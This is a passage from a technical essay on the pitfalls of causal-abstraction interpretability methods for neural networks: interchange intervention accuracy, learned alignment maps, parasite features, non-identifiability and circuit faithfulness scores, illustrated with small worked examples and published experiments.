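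Averaging also hides where the errors are. Swaps that should set B to 1 never fail, while swaps that should set it to 0 fail in 3/16 of cases. Averaging the two gives an error of 3/32, half of what the third version of approximate abstraction would give for the output. Averaging over A and B as well brings the overall IIA to 95.3%.

The error would matter to someone who wanted to change the network. Suppose an engineer cuts the direct connection from a to the output, expecting the output to stop depending on x and y. According to the explanation, the output would then equal z. In the network, the output becomes b, which is z OR (x AND y), so the cut doesn't change the output for any input.

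Constructive abstraction rules out this explanation without any intervention. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both set b to 1, but B is 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so no map from b to B can be right on both. Geiger and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on the theory that the abstraction relation fails for an alignment whenever two inputs produce the same activations but different high-level values. IIA can still be calculated in such cases because the calculation uses only the outputs.

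### Restricted inputs

All six failures in the second test involve the source (1, 1, 0). If a dataset lacks that input, the IIA is 100% for both variables, but the network still has the same dependence. Reading b after swapping a would reveal it in 3 of the 49 remaining pairs.

If the set of inputs is narrow enough, even comparing every high-level variable may not reveal the error. One example is a network with two input bits, X₁ and X₂. X₃ copies X₁, X₄ copies X₂, and the output X₅ copies X₃, so the output depends only on X₁. The proposed explanation is a chain Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃ in which each variable copies the one before, with Y₁ aligned with X₂, Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅. In this explanation, the cause of the output is incorrectly given as X₂ instead of X₁.

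If we test only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the explanation passes. Without interventions, every variable in the chain has the right value. If we force Y₂ and X₃ to the same value, 0 or 1, the outputs also agree. The error appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the chain outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

One answer is to attach a condition to the explanation, such as "valid when X₁ = X₂". Its predictions are then correct, but it still misdescribes the computation, because X₂ plays no part in producing the output even on those inputs. People usually want a mechanistic explanation to predict what will happen on inputs they haven't tried, and this one would mislead them.

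No test on a finite set of inputs, including IIA, can guarantee anything about untested inputs without further assumptions, because someone can always construct a second network that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently on the next one. But some sets of inputs are much worse than others. In the IOI task, the name that occurs twice is also the subject of the second clause in every sentence, so interchanges between these sentences can't show whether a component responds to the repetition or to the grammatical role. A few sentences in which the repeated name is not the subject of the second clause would help more than thousands of additional sentences from the same template.

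### Splitting the average

An intermediate score is hard to interpret. If 70% of interchanges succeed, the explanation may be right for most inputs or misleading about all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) pose this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* and try to solve it by using different explanations for different inputs.

One experiment used GPT-2 small, fine-tuned until it could add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 without errors. For each layer, the experiment tested several hypotheses about what the network had computed so far: a single number, the sum of two numbers, or the total. Each hypothesis was aligned with the network using distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in activation space to swap. The network still represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only the total was left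 by layer 11. In the layers between, X + Y fitted better than the other two partial sums, but not perfectly.

The hypothesis that a layer represents the total scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not added anything yet. It could hardly fail, since it requires only that the inputs affect the output through the aligned directions, not that one number is added before another. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. Explanations that claim fewer independences can be wrong in fewer ways, so comparing IIA scores favours them.

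To correct for this, they measure strength alongside IIA. The strength of a combined explanation is the share of inputs that it assigns to a non-trivial model. A greedy algorithm uses the interchange results for every pair of inputs to find the largest group it can on which some hypothesis reaches a chosen IIA. It assigns that group to the hypothesis, then repeats the process on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model. Because the algorithm selects each group by its IIA, a high IIA within a group is expected, and the informative result is how many inputs the groups cover.

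They tried this on the addition task and on a Boolean task with 64 possible inputs, in which GPT-2 small evaluates expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". On the Boolean task, when they required an IIA of 100% at layer 10, no single hypothesis covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination of two hypotheses covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they required only 80%, every single and combined hypothesis covered every input, so an IIA of 80% does little to distinguish the hypotheses on this task. One likely reason is that the answer is a single bit, so a failed intervention often gives the right answer by chance. A layer may also hold several of the candidate quantities at once, so more than one hypothesis can be true.

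Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep a single explanation and look for the inputs on which it works. They build a graph whose nodes are inputs and join two inputs if interchanges between them succeed in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are joined, and treat the remaining inputs as badly explained. To test whether this division holds beyond the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

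For their first task, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate o₅ = (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each of the three conditions is true half the time, and it reached 99.7% accuracy. They found an alignment for the final answer o₅ at one position in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78%. The well-explained group consisted mostly of inputs on which "o₁ AND o₂" is false. On those inputs o₅ equals o₃, so activations that carry only o₃ appear to carry o₅, which is the restricted-input problem in a trained network. If the three conditions are independent, activations that carried only o₃ would score 13/16, or 81%, close to the 78% they measured.

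Li and colleagues also used the division to fix the explanation. They added "o₁ AND o₂" as a separate variable, found a nearly perfect alignment for it, and repeated the procedure at an earlier layer to separate o₁ from o₂. Starting from the output alone, they recovered the whole structure. They concluded that the network computes (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, not (o₁ OR o₃) AND (o₂ OR o₃). Input–output tests cannot distinguish these formulas because they are logically equivalent.

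The second task was entity binding in Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answers a question about one of them. According to the hypothesis, the model finds the answer through the position of the relevant statement in the list. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but badly for the six in between. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based on position alone, and 98% on those selected by a classifier based on features of the model's internal activations.

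High scores within a group can also mean very little. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for directions in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language spoken in a city. The alignment had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but about 98% within two groups of cities, one mostly English-speaking and the other mostly Spanish-speaking. If every city in a group has the same language, swapping the language should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would still score well. Li and colleagues conclude that the directions separate a few major languages but don't represent language in general.

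Both methods have mainly been tested on explanations with one intermediate variable at a time. Li and colleagues expect that large, well-explained groups will be harder to find when several variables interact. Explanations with several intermediate variables are also the ones that can be missing an arrow between two of them.

### How the choice of interventions changes the score

The score for the three-bit network depends on which swaps we count. It is 100% if we only swap a, 90.6% if we only swap b, and 95.3% if we do each half the time. If we swap both together from the same source, it is 100% again, because the copied values agree. The score also depends on how often each input occurs. If z is 1 on 90% of inputs instead of half, the score for swapping only b rises above 98%.

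Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers make these choices explicit. He defines the score as an average over a declared distribution of inputs, D, and a declared distribution of interventions, Π. Each test gives a result between 0 and 1, and the aim is to estimate its true mean, θ, from n tests. For a number of tests fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ,

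|observed mean − θ| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

To get a 95% interval that extends 0.01 on either side of the observed score, set δ = 0.05 and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445 interventions.

This holds for networks of any size, and more tests are needed to support a claim that something never happens. Even if all 18,445 interventions succeeded, an exact binomial calculation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,000.

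The formula also assumes that nobody checks the results early and stops when they look good, though people often do this. Asiaee therefore recommends confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone checks them. The simple version gives wider intervals, with a half-width of 0.046 after 5,000 tests, compared with 0.019 for the fixed-size formula. A second version, based on a betting scheme, uses the observed variance and narrows quickly when nearly all tests give the same result.

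He tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The "explanations" were reduced versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Each test took two images and swapped every retained unit with probability p, in both the original and the reduced network, then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. The results with 256 units were as follows.

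| Method of reduction | IIA at p = 0.5 | IIA at p = 0.1 | Tests needed to certify 90% at p = 0.1, simple version | Same, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units with learned linear maps | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Remove units at random | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The same reduced network can score 99% or 69% depending on p. Both numbers are correct, but reporting only one would mislead readers. At p = 0.5, none of the reduced networks could be certified at 90%, and a fourth method, which set units to zero, scored about 10%, roughly the same as guessing among ten digits.

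How outputs were compared also mattered, but only for the more drastic swaps. With p at 0.2 or below, three measures of disagreement gave overlapping intervals. At p = 0.5, comparing the predicted digits gave 67.4%, while comparing the full output probabilities gave 57.8%, and their intervals did not overlap.

Asiaee's second experiment used a different score, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. He ran the model on a corrupted sentence, restored the activations of selected heads from the original sentence, and measured how much of the lost logit difference came back. Restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of it. The betting version certified a recovery of at least 90% for the largest circuit after 102 tests, while the simple version needed 1,875.

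Going from 3 heads to 13 raised the recovery by less than one percentage point, but the other ten heads may still matter to the task. The three heads are name movers, which work near the end of the computation, so their restored outputs already include whatever earlier heads contributed. The recovery estimate, though precise, is therefore weak evidence about which heads an explanation can leave out.

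Asiaee acknowledges that his method can show how accurately a score has been estimated, but not that the score measures the right thing. In the three-bit network, more tests would only confirm that the IIA for A is 100%.

### The case for a graded score

Geiger and colleagues defend graded measures in the 2023 paper on practical grounds. Exact abstraction fails if a single interchange out of a million fails, so it can't be used to rank imperfect explanations, which researchers need to do. Researchers also need different standards for different purposes, since a safety-critical set of inputs may require a perfect explanation while a rougher one is enough for others. A common framework, in which IIA is one option among several, makes the results of different methods easier to compare.

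The 2022 paper makes the related argument that the higher the IIA, the more justified we are in reasoning about the high-level model instead of the network. Beckers and colleagues add that, in science generally, the purpose of an abstraction is often to ignore rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, is useful even though it fails for gases far from equilibrium.

IIA is a much harder test than ordinary accuracy, and it revealed a problem in both of the small Boolean networks above, even though they answered every input correctly. But the argument from justification is most convincing for predictions that resemble the tested interchanges. An average over outputs gives much less support to a specific claim that A does not affect B, as the perfect score for A in the three-bit network shows.

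There is also a practical reason to compare only outputs. Everyone agrees on how to read a network's answer, but reading an intermediate variable requires a map from activations to values. Experimenters build that map from activations the network produces on real inputs, so it is undefined for activations that only an intervention can create. Checking every high-level variable after every intervention is easy when b is a single bit, but may therefore be impossible in a large network.

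The framework does offer a way to test a missing arrow using outputs alone. Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchange interventions, in which the copied activations themselves come from a run with an intervention. To test whether a affects b:

1. Run the network on the source input and record a.
2. Run it on the base input with a overwritten, and record the resulting value of b.
3. Run it on the base input again, leave a alone, and overwrite b with the value from the second step.

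If A does not affect B, the final output should be the same as on the untouched base input. In the three-bit network, it differs in 3/32 of cases, so this test detects the dependence that swapping a alone missed. But the test detects only half of the cases in which b changes, because in the other half a is 1 on the base input, which keeps the output at 1 regardless of b.

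## Learned alignments that create the appearance of a separate variable

Every interchange intervention needs an alignment. We can guess one for a network with a handful of neurons, but a large network has too many candidates, so researchers usually train the alignment to make the interventions succeed and then report how often they do (the IIA). A high IIA may therefore mean either that the network has the hypothesised variable or only that the trained alignment produces the required outputs in some other way.

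### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier methods tried one group of neurons after another, which is slow and fails if a variable doesn't have its own neurons.

The two neurons described earlier store x₁ and x₂ along axes tilted by 20 degrees, so an interchange works cleanly only if we first rotate the axes back. DAS learns such a rotation.

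1. Choose a layer, and decide how many rotated coordinates, k, will stand for the high-level variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix R, which is random at first.
3. Overwrite the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source.
4. Undo the rotation and let the network finish its run.
5. Compare the output with the high-level model's output under the matching intervention, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.

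If k is 1, learning R amounts to choosing one direction v of length 1. Writing h_b and h_s for the base and source activations, the swap produces

h′ = h_b + ⟨v, h_s − h_b⟩ v,

where ⟨v, h⟩ is the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and returns true if both pairs match or neither does. In the first of three layers, DAS found an alignment for the two "this pair matches" variables with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the training data, so they show that a suitable rotation exists but don't measure how well it works on new inputs.

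### What a successful alignment leaves open

An explanation based on DAS usually claims that the chosen subspace carries the variable to the output and that no other route does. The second claim is an independence claim. It implies that, with the subspace held fixed, anything else the network stores about the variable has no effect on the output. Training rewards only swaps that produce the right output, so it doesn't test whether the network normally uses the subspace or whether it also uses other routes.

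Even if the network uses the subspace, the subspace may not hold the variable that the explanation names. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one word changed, such as "taxi" to "car". DAS aligned part of layer 9 with a variable for whether the first word entails the second, again with an IIA of 100%. They then trained another rotation inside that subspace and found that it split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace therefore held the two words rather than a judgement about them, and an explanation with a single entailment variable at this layer would place the comparison too early. In the matching task, the same procedure scored no better than chance, which supports the claim that the network computes whether each pair matches.

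Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the matching task at chance. Training the rotation didn't raise IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it did when they were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They take this as reassurance that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. But it also means that the search can raise IIA even in a random network if the layer is large enough, and language models have large layers.

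### A disconnected direction and a dormant one

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way a subspace can pass the test without carrying the variable. It requires two directions in activation space. The first, called disconnected, differs between inputs but has no effect on later layers. The second, called dormant, doesn't differ between inputs but would change the output if activated. A direction halfway between them can pick up the difference along the disconnected direction and convert it into movement along the dormant one.

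Three hidden numbers are enough to show how this works. On an input x, let

h₁ = 2x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and output = h₂ + h₃.

The network copies x to the output through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected from the output and h₂ is dormant. Let v be the unit vector (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the h₁ and h₂ directions. For base x = 1 and source x = 3, the activations differ by (4, 0, 2), and the component of that difference along v is (2, 2, 0).

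| What we swap | Hidden state afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction v | (4, 2, 1) | 3 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (6, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (2, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Everything except v | (4, −2, 3) | 1 |

Swapping v gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, so its IIA is 100%. But v lies within the plane of h₁ and h₂, and swapping that whole plane doesn't change the answer. Relative to swaps of the plane, the dependence in the explanation is spurious.

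The explanation also implies a spurious independence. Changing h₃ while holding the position along v fixed changes the output from 1 to 3, which would not happen if v carried x and nothing else mattered. A cruder test would miss this because swapping everything except v raises h₃ by 2 and lowers h₂ by 2, and the two effects cancel (last row of the table). Someone who tested v and then everything else together would see both results appear to support the false explanation.

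Makelov and colleagues argue that locating a feature is a different goal from changing the output as if the feature had changed, and requires additional evidence. They do not conclude that patching subspaces is useless for interpretability.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so searching for illusions may lead researchers to reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments, but still credit the examples with pushing the field forward. Geiger is also an author of the later conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

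Their objection partly concerns the null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores x as (x, x) and the next layer reads only the second number. The network writes x along (1, 1), so that is the natural direction for x. Part of that direction is in the null space, but swapping the value along it moves the network from one ordinary state to another and changes the output for the right reason. So using the null space is not a fault in itself.

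In the three-number network, v is clearly the wrong answer because we can see that the network uses h₃ to compute its output. Nobody can see this directly in a trained network, and researchers disagree about which criterion to use instead. A geometric criterion such as "uses the null space" is easy to check but rejects some good explanations. Asking whether the network computes with the direction is closer to what people want to know, but much harder to test.

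### Alignment maps without limits

DAS uses rotations because many researchers expect networks to represent variables as directions in activation space, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this assumption, and evidence suggests that some representations are not simple directions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. This is a reason to allow more flexible alignment maps, as long as they are reversible.

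*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves, under five assumptions, that the test is uninformative when the alignment map is unrestricted.

- There are at most countably many possible inputs, which is true of finite strings of text.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would produce it.
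- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and still leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

If all five hold, some reversible map aligns the network perfectly with the algorithm for every interchange intervention. The proof constructs this map layer by layer. Since no information is lost, the activations identify the input, and a flexible enough map can compute from them any value the algorithm uses. The map puts this value in one coordinate and stores the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the combination of coordinates may not match any real input, so the map can be defined to send it to activations that produce the required output.

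"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that solves the same task and fits into the network's layers. Within those limits, an IIA of 100% adds no evidence beyond the network's correct answers. It cannot support the claim that there is no arrow between two variables, because an algorithm with the arrow and one without it would both score 100%.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps built from reversible neural networks. On the matching task from the DAS paper, rotations reproduced the original pattern, in which IIA falls sharply by the third layer. With a non-linear map, IIA was close to its maximum at every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

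For one algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map. This algorithm stores the first object unchanged and leaves all the comparisons for the final step. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map reached over 99% IIA on those 1,000. The map was probably too small to fit the larger set, so the low IIA is little evidence about whether the network uses the algorithm.

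They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the IOI task. Their high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". It uses this variable to pick one of the two names. Only the two largest language models learned the task, but the non-linear map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size.

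The theorem doesn't cover these models, because a randomly initialised model doesn't solve the task. The result is therefore worse for the method than the theorem alone suggests, since the map must have supplied the ability the model lacked. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored close to 100% at every step before that. Rotations scored that high only near the end of training, roughly in line with the model's own performance.

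This fit on random models depends on testing with names that also appear in the training set. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% and rotations scored reasonably well. Unlike the standard test, testing on new names distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that had not.

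Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that allowing only linear alignment maps may miss variables the network really has, while removing the restriction makes the result uninformative. They compare this dilemma to an older debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A complex probe may itself learn to compute the property instead of finding it in the network. Researchers proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and suggest linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations.

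### Parasite features

Linear alignment maps can also make a variable appear separate when it is not. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly, so that "the key" is followed by "is" and "the keys" by "are". The model is given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. The neuron's output connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. But intervening along a direction at 45 degrees between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb can turn a difference in gender into a difference between "is" and "are". A learned alignment could then support the false hypothesis that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

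This resembles the subspace illusion, but it only requires that the model not normally connect the gender and verb directions. It doesn't require a null space or a dormant direction. The model may use the gender direction elsewhere, and it uses the verb direction all the time.

The formal version concerns a hypothesised variable with two values, 0 and 1. A discriminative direction d separates inputs by that value: the activations extend further than δ_d along d if the value is 1, and further than δ_d the opposite way if it is 0. A steering direction s controls the output: beyond δ_s along s, the network gives the answer that goes with 1, and beyond δ_s the opposite way, the answer that goes with 0. The theorem assumes that

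1. a steering direction exists,
2. a discriminative direction exists, and
3. the two directions are not parallel, and gap / spread > (max + δ_s) / (2δ_d).

Here "gap" is the smallest distance between any input's position along s and the nearest steering threshold, "max" is the largest distance of any input from zero along s, and "spread" is the largest difference along d between two inputs with the same value. Under these assumptions, some invertible linear map aligns the network with the hypothesised algorithm, whether or not the two directions are related.

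The construction is simple when d and s are at right angles. The swap takes the difference between the source and base along d and moves the base along s by λ times that difference. It also moves the base along d, which doesn't matter here. The third assumption guarantees that some λ works. Suppose both thresholds are 1, the spread is 0.2, and every input lies between 2 and 3 from zero along s, on either side. The gap between the inputs and the nearer threshold is then at least 1, and any λ between 2 and 5 works. With λ = 3, a source with the opposite value moves the base by more than 6, enough to take it from −3 past the threshold on the other side. A source with the same value moves the base by at most 0.6, which is too little to cross the gap.

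An exact match also requires the network to give the algorithm's answer before any swap, because a swap changes nothing when the source and base are the same. The network already gives the algorithm's answer for addition but not for the invented rule about gender and verbs, so for that rule the experiment can only measure how far the swaps shift the output.

An ordinary rotation is more constrained because it must measure and move along the same direction and can't amplify the difference. Sutter and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter assumptions, including that δ_d is larger than max + δ_s, which means the inputs are already very far apart along d.

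### Gender agreement and carrying the one

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the activations and applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and the experiment then swaps one of the results. To test the thought experiment, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained such a map on Pythia-1B to make "the man next to the counter" lead to "is" and "the woman next to the counter" lead to "are". The map had strong effects on held-out pairs across layers, stronger than those of a plain rotation.

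The more flexible map's advantage over rotations varied between models. The score is the logarithm of how much the swap favours the target verb. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53, so a rotation did just as well. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether rotations find parasite features there too.

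Nobody would seriously propose that rule for verbs, so finding it is harmless. The addition experiment is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a public benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that the model might use a "carry the one" variable, which is true when the last digits add up to more than 9. For 27 + 64, switching this variable off should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but after training on 34,400 pairs, the more flexible map found an alignment that worked well, especially at layer 20.

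Further tests suggest that this alignment creates the appearance of a carry variable that the model doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. The answer rose or fell by 10 only when they moved a prompt far enough along the other diagonal. In a control experiment on subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts each lay in the region for their own verb, as they should if the model uses the variable.

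The map can also be trained to make the carry variable change the answer by any whole number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy for each. Switching on a carry can't add both 10 and 7, so success at adding 10 is very weak evidence that the model uses this plane to carry the one.

Finally, removing the plane from the activations at layer 20 lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average (± 0.13). The plane therefore matters slightly more than a random one, but the model adds almost as well without it.

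Like the direction v in the three-number network, this alignment misleads in two ways. First, the learned swap creates the apparent dependence of the tens digit on the carry through this plane by joining the two directions. Moving a prompt to where prompts of the other kind normally lie should leave the answer unchanged. Second, the alignment hides the route the model uses. Placing the carry in this plane implies that the tens digit doesn't get it from anywhere else, yet Llama gets nearly every sum right with the plane removed, so deleting the plane would not disable carrying.

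Sutter and colleagues (2026) caution that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so a small drop in accuracy in the removal test is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model wasn't using the plane. The results also don't show that Llama lacks a carry variable, since it might represent one non-linearly.

Testing on new inputs showed that the alignments to random Pythia models were spurious, but it doesn't reliably catch parasite features. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". Sutter and colleagues trained a map that used the topic, food or entertainment, to control whether the judgement was positive or negative. On test sentences with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swaps made through the map still increased the probability of the target judgement relative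 to the other by a factor of 37. The effect generalised because Llama does separate food from entertainment and has a direction that controls sentiment, although the connection between the two is false.

No one knows how often parasite features mislead researchers in practice. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions for these features are common, and they easily constructed examples. But so far, the carry is the only example that matches a hypothesis other researchers had seriously proposed.

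### Several explanations for one network

Parasite features are part of a wider problem, which is that many alignments can pass the same test. In the three-number network, swapping a single direction (a, b, c) gives the right output for every pair of inputs whenever

2ab + 2ac + bc = a² + b².

This holds for (0, 0, 1), the true route through h₃, for (1, 1, 0), the illusion, and for infinitely many others, such as (4, 8, 1). All of them have an IIA of 100%, but (0, 0, 1) implies that the output doesn't depend on h₁ or h₂, while (1, 1, 0) implies that it doesn't depend on h₃.

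Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in trained networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Sutter and colleagues (2025) summarise the findings as showing that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with several subspaces. Causal abstraction is therefore non-identifiable, meaning that its evidence does not determine a single explanation.

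An experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows that competing explanations can disagree about missing arrows. The network receives three pairs of objects. Let p, q and r stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. Two algorithms give the same answer on every input.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variables | Output | Variables that depend on q |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | A = p AND q, B = q AND r | A OR B | Both |
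| And-Or | C = q, D = p OR r | C AND D | Only C |

And-Or has no arrow from q to D, while in And-Or-And both variables depend on q. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use each algorithm, by the interchange intervention training described earlier, so they knew which algorithm was correct for each network. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored 100% at the layer where they had installed it. The wrong one scored about 75% in the network trained on And-Or-And and about 65% in the network trained on And-Or. With a more powerful, non-linear map, both algorithms scored at or close to 100% in both networks. So the difference between having and lacking the arrow from q to D showed up in the scores only with rotations.

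In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) respond to non-identifiability by arguing that evidence generally narrows the possible explanations to an equivalence class, a set that the available tests cannot tell apart. They recommend that researchers state which class they have found instead of claiming a unique answer. New kinds of test can divide the class further. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

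This is a good answer to the complaint that non-identifiability makes seeking such explanations pointless, because a claim can be secure even when the full explanation isn't. The evidence supports leaving out an arrow if every explanation in the class lacks it, but if some include it, the evidence doesn't settle whether it belongs, however high the scores are. The arrow from q is unsettled in this way with the non-linear map. In the three-number network, swapping h₃ alone is the equivalent of the magnet, because it immediately rules out (1, 1, 0).

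Sutter and colleagues (2026) point out that an alignment between a network and an algorithm could be spurious even if it is the only one. A search limited to simple maps might find exactly one solution, and that solution might join two unrelated directions.

### Activations outside their normal range

Many of these false alignments put the network into a state that no real input produces. In the three-number network, h₂ is always 0 in normal operation, but swapping v sets it to 2. Grant and colleagues examine this problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025). Sutter and colleagues (2026) describe divergent representations as involving directions that are inactive in the network's own computation but become active under an intervention. Divergence is harmless if it stays within the null space, where it does not affect later layers, but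 pernicious if it triggers computation that real inputs do not.

The three-number network can show both kinds. Swapping h₁ and h₂ together produces (6, 0, 1), which is abnormal because h₁ is always twice h₃ on real inputs, but nothing in the network uses h₁, so the output is unaffected. Swapping v produces (4, 2, 1), where the abnormal value of h₂ changes the output. A check that flagged every unusual state would reject both, so it would also need to test whether the unusual part has any effect.

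Sutter and colleagues classify parasite features as a kind of pernicious divergence, but such a check could miss them. The steering direction may be active on many ordinary inputs. When a swap changes the model's prediction after "the woman" from "is" to "are", the resulting activations may be close to those a real plural subject would produce. The activations before and after the swap would then each look normal, and only the change from one to the other would be something the model never does.

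## Circuit faithfulness scores and their dependence on the ablation

A circuit explanation needs no learned alignment if its variables are the network's own heads, MLPs or neurons. It mainly claims that the rest of the network doesn't matter for the task. Researchers summarise how well this holds in a faithfulness score, which depends heavily on how they ablate those other components.

### What faithfulness, completeness and minimality test

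Let M be the whole model, C the circuit and C̄ its complement. Write m(S) for the average readout, such as the logit difference, when the components in S run normally and the experimenter ablates all the others. With everything ablated, the readout is m(∅). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two normalised scores:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

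completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is the good result.

Wang and colleagues had defined completeness more broadly for the IOI circuit. They required that removing any subset K of the circuit should leave the circuit and the whole model performing about equally well:

|m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| is small for every K ⊆ C.

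If K is the entire circuit, the left side becomes the difference between m(∅) and m(C̄), which is what the normalised score measures. Their minimality criterion requires that for every component v in the circuit, there is some set K of other circuit components for which

|m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large.

| Criterion | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | While the circuit runs normally, the answer does not depend on the state of the complement |
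| Completeness | Once the circuit is gone, the answer no longer depends on the input through any other route |
| Minimality | Every component in the circuit does affect the answer, at least when some others are missing |

Minimality guards against invented dependences, while faithfulness and completeness test independence claims. A circuit can score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness. Suppose a model has two routes to the answer, worth 3.8 and 3 logits, but its logit difference can't exceed 4. A researcher finds the stronger route and reports it as the circuit.

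| What runs normally | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 4 | |
| Circuit only | 3.8 | Faithfulness 0.95 |
| Complement only | 3 | Completeness 0.75 |
| Nothing | 0 | |

Deleting this circuit would leave three quarters of the behaviour intact. If the effects of the two routes were additive, the two numerators would sum to the denominator, so a faithfulness of 0.95 would guarantee a completeness of 0.05. Inferring from a high faithfulness score that the complement can't do the task therefore assumes additivity.

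Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2 small. They built a simpler IOI circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the model's 3.56, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit scored better on faithfulness, but removing random sets of heads or whole groups showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed those tests, but a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. In the minimality test, every head in the full circuit changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value for some choice of K.

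### One circuit, many scores

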